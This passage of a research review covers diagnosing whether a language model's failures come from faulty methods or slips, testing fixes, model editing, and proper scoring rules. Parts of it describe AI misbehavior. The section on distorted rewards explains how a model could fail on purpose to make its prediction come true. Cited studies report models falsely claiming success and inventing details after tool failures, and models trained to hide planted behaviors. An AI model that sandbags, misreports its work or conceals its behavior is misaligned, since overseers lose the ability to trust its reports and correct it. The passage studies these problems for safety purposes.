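Tsui's result seems to conflict with Ye and colleagues', since training on about 5,000 solutions from reasoning models was enough to make Llama-3.1-8B correct itself much more often. But Ye and colleagues' model started out with no training on corrections, whereas Llama had already been trained on a vast range of ordinary text and could correct many errors when given the word "Wait". The further training may mostly have taught Llama to use an ability it already had.

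Corrected mistakes teach a model to notice and replace a wrong step, but that is different from diagnosing the cause. Ye and colleagues made fake mistakes by inserting a random later step of the solution too early, then following it with the proper step. These worked nearly as well as carefully constructed errors. Since such examples contain no information about why a model goes wrong, they probably teach a general habit of checking whether a step is ready to be taken. That habit should help with slips but not with method errors, because a pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger would find every step ready.

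### Assigning the cause before changing the model

Training a model on its failures assumes that the model was at fault, but in a working product the instructions may be wrong or a tool may have failed. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent for food delivery that learns from its own conversations. Every confirmed failure must be traced to a cause before anyone changes the model.

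| Cause of the failure | Response |
|---|---|
| The model made a wrong decision, although its instructions and tools were sound | Train the model on a repaired decision |
| The instructions were wrong or ambiguous | Rewrite the instructions |
| A tool or the surrounding software misbehaved | Repair the software |
| The judge was mistaken in calling it a failure | Recalibrate the judge and discard the label |
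| A service timed out or lost data | Restore the service and draw no conclusion about quality |

To assign the cause, the system replays the conversation where possible and varies the model, the instructions and the tools one at a time. If it can't isolate a cause, the case keeps an "unknown" label. Without this diagnosis, a model might learn to work around a broken tool, and that habit could do harm once someone repaired the tool.

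When the model was at fault, the system cuts the conversation off just before the first wrong decision and writes the smallest repair that would make the decision acceptable. The repair can't use information that arrived later, because that would teach the model to state things it could not have known. For example, an agent might learn from a tool only that a courier has not picked up an order, but tell the customer that the restaurant is still preparing it. The repair can remove the unsupported claim, but it can't add the order's true status if the agent had no way to know it.

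The model then makes the decision again in its own words, while a frozen copy of it reads the same conversation along with the diagnosis and the repair. Training moves the model's probabilities for each token toward those of the copy. When Jiang and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate the repairs, training collapsed. When they trained it to prefer the repair over the original decision, it began handing customers straight to human staff and passed only 15 percent of simulated cases. Training with the frozen copy kept the pass rate at 94 percent.

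In inspections of simulated conversations, the share with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42 to 1.97 percent over five rounds. GPT-5.4, which the trained model was meant to replace, had a rate of 4.60 percent. The ablations compare ways of learning from a repair, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from assigning causes first. A frontier model from another company, not the trained model itself, inspects the conversations, assigns the causes and proposes the repairs, because Jiang and colleagues expect that a model judging its own failures would reinforce its errors.

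Their rule separates the model's errors from errors with other causes, but it doesn't distinguish method errors from slips. They do count an error as the model's only if it is reproducible, and before training they replay the original model at the same point to see whether it makes the same wrong decision. That check should keep many one-off slips out of the training data, though recurring execution errors would still pass.

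None of these methods rewards a model for telling a method error from an execution slip in its own work. R³L comes closest, because the model that failed also writes the diagnosis and learns from the diagnoses that led to better retries. To train the distinction, a developer would need failures already labeled as one or the other. Liu and colleagues' method of planting a malrule in a small model could supply the method errors, and changing one digit in otherwise sound working could supply the slips. A reward for identifying the right kind of error would also have to account for false alarms.

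## Testing whether a diagnosis and its fix are right

A diagnosis is easiest to check when it predicts what the model will do next. If the model used a wrong method, it should fail most new trigger problems for that method, and if it only slipped, it should solve most of them. A developer can give the model a few of these problems and count the failures without knowing what caused the original mistake.

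### Three fresh problems

Take the error rates from the invented class of pupils. A model with the faulty method fails a trigger problem 95 percent of the time, and a model with a sound method fails it 10 percent of the time. The developer sets three new trigger problems and calls the original failure a method error if the model fails at least two. The chance of a false alarm, in which a sound method gets the blame, is

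3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

and the chance of missing a faulty method is

3 × 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007.

Rates of 2.8 and 0.7 percent are good for three short runs, but how far to trust an alarm also depends on how common method errors are. If method errors cause half of the failures tested, fewer than 3 percent of alarms are false. If they cause one in 20, about a third of alarms are false, and the developer should set more problems before changing anything.

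The test gets much weaker if the model uses the faulty method only some of the time. If it does so on a share *u* of its attempts, its failure rate on trigger problems drops to 0.95*u* + 0.1(1 − *u*). The table shows how often the developer would miss the faulty method with the three-problem test and with a 20-problem test that raises an alarm at five or more failures.

| Attempts that use the faulty method | Failure rate on trigger problems | Missed with 3 problems | Missed with 20 problems |
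|---|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 0.7% | almost never |
| Half | 52.5% | 46% | 0.3% |
| 3 in 10 | 35.5% | 71% | 11% |
| 1 in 10 | 18.5% | 91% | 69% |

The longer test has a false alarm rate of 4.3 percent, but it usually misses a faulty method that the model uses one time in ten, because a failure rate of 18.5 percent is hard to tell from 10 percent. The developer can reduce both kinds of error by checking which wrong answers the model gives. Suppose again that the faulty method always produces the predicted wrong answer and that only one slip in ten matches it. If the developer counts only matching answers and requires at least two in 20 problems to diagnose the faulty method, the miss rate falls from 69 to 37 percent and the false alarm rate from 4.3 to 1.7 percent.

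A recurring execution error can also make a model fail trigger problems, so the developer needs control problems on which the faulty method gives the right answer. For the model that used the area formula to calculate the length of fence around a pond, a pond 4 meters across is a good control, because its circumference in meters and its area in square meters are both about 12.6. If the model gets that problem wrong as often as the others, the formula is probably not the cause.

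The new problems should also differ from the original in context. Chen and colleagues' library of malrules has about five templates per malrule, and 37 percent of the templates put the problem in a real-world context such as money or measurement. For agents, *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes an automated version of the test. An explanation of a failure has to include the wrong or missing action, where in the task it occurred, the condition that triggers it and a correction. The system then creates a task with the same trigger in a different context, checks that the task is valid, and runs the same agent on it to see whether the error returns. Replaying a step of the original run can't show whether the error occurs in other contexts.

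### Failures with a known cause

The fresh-problem test checks one diagnosis at a time. To measure how often a model's diagnoses are right, researchers need failures with known causes, and the surest way to get them is to introduce the causes themselves. They could train one copy of a model on a malrule, such as multiplying only the first term in a bracket, and another copy on random errors that occur equally often. Both copies would then attempt the same problems and classify their own wrong answers as method errors or execution slips. If models can diagnose themselves, the first copy should report method errors much more often than the second.

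Researchers have built several parts of this experiment separately. Liu and colleagues trained small models on 2,000 correct examples of each type of equation, then planted malrules in them. Krestnikov trained models on random errors and on a single false rule at equal frequency, then measured which solutions the models assigned higher probability and checked the answers they generated. Neither study asked the models to diagnose their errors.

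Krestnikov's results also show two problems with the design. First, errors that are equally common in the training data may not be equally common in the trained models. In Krestnikov's larger models, random errors became less likely relative to the correct solutions, while errors from a single rule mostly did not. A judge could therefore guess which copy had the malrule from its failure rate alone, so researchers should match the failure rates of the trained models. Second, errors can look random but follow a pattern. When the wrong answers in the training data were selected from many options in a way that larger models could learn, the probability of the correct solution fell from about 55% to 43%. A model that has learned such a pattern has learned a rule, so "slip" would be the wrong diagnosis.

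*Introspection Adapters* tested an add-on that helps models describe themselves, using 56 models that had learned a hidden behavior and learned not to confess it. An investigating agent found the behavior 59 percent of the time with the add-on, compared with 53 percent with the next best tool. The agent could make ten guesses per model, which is generous for a diagnosis. The add-on did worse on behaviors that a model had before the add-on was trained. It described those correctly in 8 to 10 percent of its answers, compared with 22 to 26 percent when researchers planted the same behaviors afterward. A faulty method from a model's original training would probably be at least as hard to report.

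A model that can't identify its fault may confidently report another one. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested the same add-on with seven planted behaviors and with a control model that had none. The add-on's rate of correct reports ranged from 100 percent to zero, depending on the behavior and the training. Where the rate was near zero, more than 95 percent of the reports described a behavior the model did not have. Their own method trains a separate add-on for each model, using the data that taught that model its behavior. This method detected all seven behaviors and produced about half as many false reports. But developers often don't know which data taught a model a faulty method.

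A model may also diagnose its own error correctly without using self-knowledge. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that in the tests it examined, a simple classifier that saw only the input did as well as the model reporting on itself. The planted-error experiment therefore needs an outside model that reads the same wrong answers. If the outside model diagnoses them equally well, a developer can still use the original model's diagnoses, but they are not evidence that it has special access to its own method.

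The set of failures should also include some that are neither slips nor method errors. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) edits the records of agents' runs to plant 13 families of fault, so its researchers know the right verdict in advance. In one family, the "blameless failure", the agent attempts the right action but an outside service fails. A model that had to choose between "slip" and "method error" would be wrong either way. *CatchBench* (2026), which also plants faults in agents' runs, pairs the runs so that a detection method can succeed only by recognizing the fault, not the run.

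None of these studies gave one model a malrule and another random errors and then compared their diagnoses of their own failures.

### Testing a fix inside and outside its scope

Even a correct diagnosis can lead to a bad fix. Testing the fix requires measuring the model's accuracy before and after it, both on problems the fix is meant for and on other problems. Each measurement needs new problems, because a model that retries problems it failed often succeeds by chance.

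Averaging accuracy over all problems can hide serious harm. Suppose 20 percent of a pupil's subtractions require borrowing, and a lesson raises her accuracy on those from 5 to 90 percent. It also makes her borrow where she shouldn't, which lowers her accuracy on the other, easier problems from 98 to 85 percent. Her overall accuracy still rises from 79 to 86 percent, so the lesson looks like a success.

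The closest test of this kind for method errors comes from model editing, which changes a model's weights to correct one fact or rule without fully retraining it. In *Reforming the Mechanism*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026) edited Qwen2.5-3B to correct faulty patterns of logical inference. For example, a model may have learned that an aneurysm shows up on a scan as bleeding or swelling, but wrongly infer that a patient without bleeding has no aneurysm. They corrected one example of a pattern, then tested the model on other examples of that pattern and on different patterns. These are their results for the easiest problems.

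| Edit | Correct on the same pattern | Correct answers kept on other patterns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | |
| Ordinary light retraining (LoRA) | 64% | 85% |
| The same, after training the model to be more modular (BIMT) | 72% | 62% |
| The same, after separating the patterns inside the model (REdit) | 74% | 94% |

Ordinary retraining on one example hardly improved the pattern it was meant to fix and turned 15 percent of the correct answers elsewhere wrong. On the first column alone, BIMT ranks close to REdit, Lei and colleagues' own method. On the hardest problems, REdit raised accuracy on the edited pattern only from 45 to 55 percent. Edits tended to have more effect on patterns that shared many internal connections with the edited one, so a developer who can measure that overlap can use it to decide where to check for harm first.

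Fixes to facts have similar problems. In *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied edits to a model that answers questions about images, and kept only the edits that had worked on the original question. All of these would have passed a retry of that question, but only 62.2 percent had the right scope. Of the rest, 28.6 percent of the total failed on other versions of the question, 7.2 percent changed unrelated answers, and 2 percent did both.

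A wrong answer can also spread to related questions. A model taught that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome using MEMIT, an established editing method, might answer "Rome" when asked who built it. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that after such edits, three models preferred the new answer on 70 to 75 percent of other questions about the same subject. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 2 to 73 percent on these questions, but only from 10 to 18 percent on questions about other subjects. Testing only unrelated subjects would have missed most of the damage.

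The format of the test also matters. Older tests had the edited model complete a sentence, whereas Ye and colleagues asked it questions in an ordinary chat, where it could reason in steps. The questions, such as which river runs through the city where the tower stands, required combining the new fact with another one. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 100 for agreement with the new fact. The three models scored between 3 and 6 before MEMIT edits and between 52 and 61 after, so these edits were more useful than the older tests had suggested. But Ye and colleagues measured the spread to related questions only in the older format, so it may be different in a chat.

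A model can also apply a verbal instruction too broadly. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) gave a small model 100 pieces of feedback, each meant for certain situations. One was to answer specific Python coding questions with only a code snippet. They tested the model on requests within that scope ("Write a basic Queue class in Python"), on unrelated questions about topics such as the Haitian revolution, and on near misses, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. The near misses are the most useful because a model that reacts to the word "Python" will get them wrong.

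The test measures how much better the model followed the feedback, on a scale from −1 to 1, and how much its answers to other requests changed when they shouldn't have, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the feedback in its prompt, the model scored 0.68 for improvement and 0.50 for unwanted change. When it first reasoned about whether the feedback applied, unwanted change fell to 0.25, but improvement fell too, to 0.40. Training it on examples of where the feedback did and did not apply gave 0.56 for improvement and 0.15 for unwanted change. The model is old and small, and the measure of unwanted change includes random differences between answers, so some of the 0.50 may be noise. The same test would suit the lessons that agents keep in memory.

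### Scoring a stated probability

A model that puts the chance of a method error at 70 percent gives a developer more to work with than one that just says "method error", because the developer can compare the number with the threshold for changing the method. The number is useful only if the model has no reason to shade it. The Brier score gives a penalty of

(*q* − *y*)²,

where *q* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the failure was a method error and 0 if it was not. If the evidence supports 70 percent, saying 70 percent costs 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 on average, while saying 100 percent costs 0.30. Any number other than 70 percent costs more than 0.21.

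Scoring rules with this property are called proper. The plain distance between *q* and *y* is not proper. If the true probability is 70 percent, the average penalty is 0.42 for saying 70 percent but only 0.30 for saying 100 percent, so a model would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

A model's score should be compared with a baseline. If 20 percent of failures are method errors, always predicting 20 percent gives a score of 0.16, so only a model that scores lower has shown that it can tell one failure from another. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which scores models' confidence on questions with four options, counts a refusal as a random answer with 25 percent confidence. Leaving refusals out would favor models that refuse the hard questions. A researcher could similarly score "I can't tell" as a prediction at the base rate, which is 20 percent in this example.

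Training with such scores can teach models to give better probabilities. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), every version of a model trained with these scores as rewards made better calibrated forecasts than the original, meaning that events given a 70 percent chance happened closer to 70 percent of the time. The forecasts were about outside events, and a model may find it harder to diagnose its own failures.

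The score also depends on a trustworthy *y*. For a planted error, the researchers know *y*. For an ordinary failure, the developer can ask for the probability that the model will fail at least two of three new trigger problems, then test the model on them. A majority verdict on the cause from several models would take less work to get, but a proper score rewards a model for predicting whatever defines *y*. If the panel mistakes slips for deeper misunderstandings, as the models Cohn and colleagues tested did, the model will learn to make the same mistake.

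High agreement between raters doesn't solve this. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) had two AI raters classify 232 replies in which a model had failed to reject an impossible problem. The raters agreed very closely (kappa = 0.89), but no person checked the labels, and Yang and Wang call that part of the study exploratory. They could check some of the conclusions by comparing the numbers in the replies with solutions to a corrected version of the problem.

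### When rewards distort the diagnosis

Suppose a developer retrains a model on its method errors but not its slips, and the model tends to earn more reward when it reports a slip. Training will then make the model report slips more often, whatever caused the failure. This can happen even if the model has no goal of avoiding correction. Scoring the label against three new trigger problems counters the effect, because a model that reports a slip and then fails all three loses reward for the wrong label.

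But that score can reward a model for failing on purpose if the model making the prediction also takes the test. A model with an even chance of failing gets a Brier penalty of 0.25 for an honest prediction. If it predicts failure with certainty and then fails on purpose, its penalty is zero. A reward for consistency has the same flaw, because a model that says it always uses the area formula can make that true by using it again.

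*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) deals with a similar problem in training models to state how confident they are in an answer. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty on the stated confidence. If a model has a chance *s* of being right and says so, its expected reward is

*s* − *s*(1 − *s*) = *s*².

Giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns exactly 0, and an honest attempt never has a lower expected score. This holds only if the penalty is small enough. If the developer doubled it, a model with a 30 percent chance of being right would expect 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 for trying, and would do better to fail on purpose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the logarithmic score, which is also proper, has this flaw because its penalty has no upper limit. At a 50 percent chance, an honest attempt would earn 0.5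 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average.

For diagnoses, a developer could add the same reward for correct answers, or give the trigger problems to a copy of the model that hasn't seen the prediction and earns reward only for solving them. These safeguards are untested on models that diagnose their own errors.

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that models misreport failures under pressure from a prompt. The researchers gave six models 100 tasks with a visible tool failure, such as a crashed test program or a missing attachment. The models only had to write a reply to the user. They did this with ordinary instructions, with an added instruction to be open about failures, or with an "evidence contract", a form with fields for the status, evidence, limitation and next action. People then labeled the 3,600 replies.

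| Replies that | Ordinary instructions | Told to be open | Evidence contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed success | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Invented details | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Were useful | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

Claude Sonnet 5 falsely claimed success in 34 percent of its replies under ordinary instructions and in none with the contract. Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and weaker model, did so in only 6 percent under ordinary instructions. The first three models tested falsely claimed success 85 percent of the time when the user demanded a choice between fixed options, but almost never on neutral requests. However, each kind of pressure came with different tasks, so the wording of the request may not explain the whole gap.

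A tool had failed in every task, so a model that always reported failure would have had a perfect record. The study so can't show whether the contract would make models report failure even when they had succeeded. A similar form for diagnoses could have fields for the suspected cause, the evidence for it and a problem that would test it, but it would need trials on correct work as well as on failures.

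A model can also describe a flaw correctly and still choose the wrong label. Yang and Wang gave 14 models mechanics problems that were impossible as stated, such as one in which a gauge reading contradicted the physics of a beam. Each reply had to end with "solved" or "cannot solve". Three recent Claude models failed to reject the problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of those, the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected version and reported "solved", so a program that read only the status would have missed the warning.

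When Yang and Wang replaced the label "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, three of four models rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three of the four also solved fewer valid ones. A developer who asks a model to choose between "slip" and "method error" should therefore also read its explanation, and test the form on failures with known causes before relying on it.

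Some poor work is neither a method error nor an execution slip. A model may be able to do a task well but do it badly when the task has a certain stated purpose, without disclosing this. Testers can expose this failure by changing the stated purpose and keeping the work the same.
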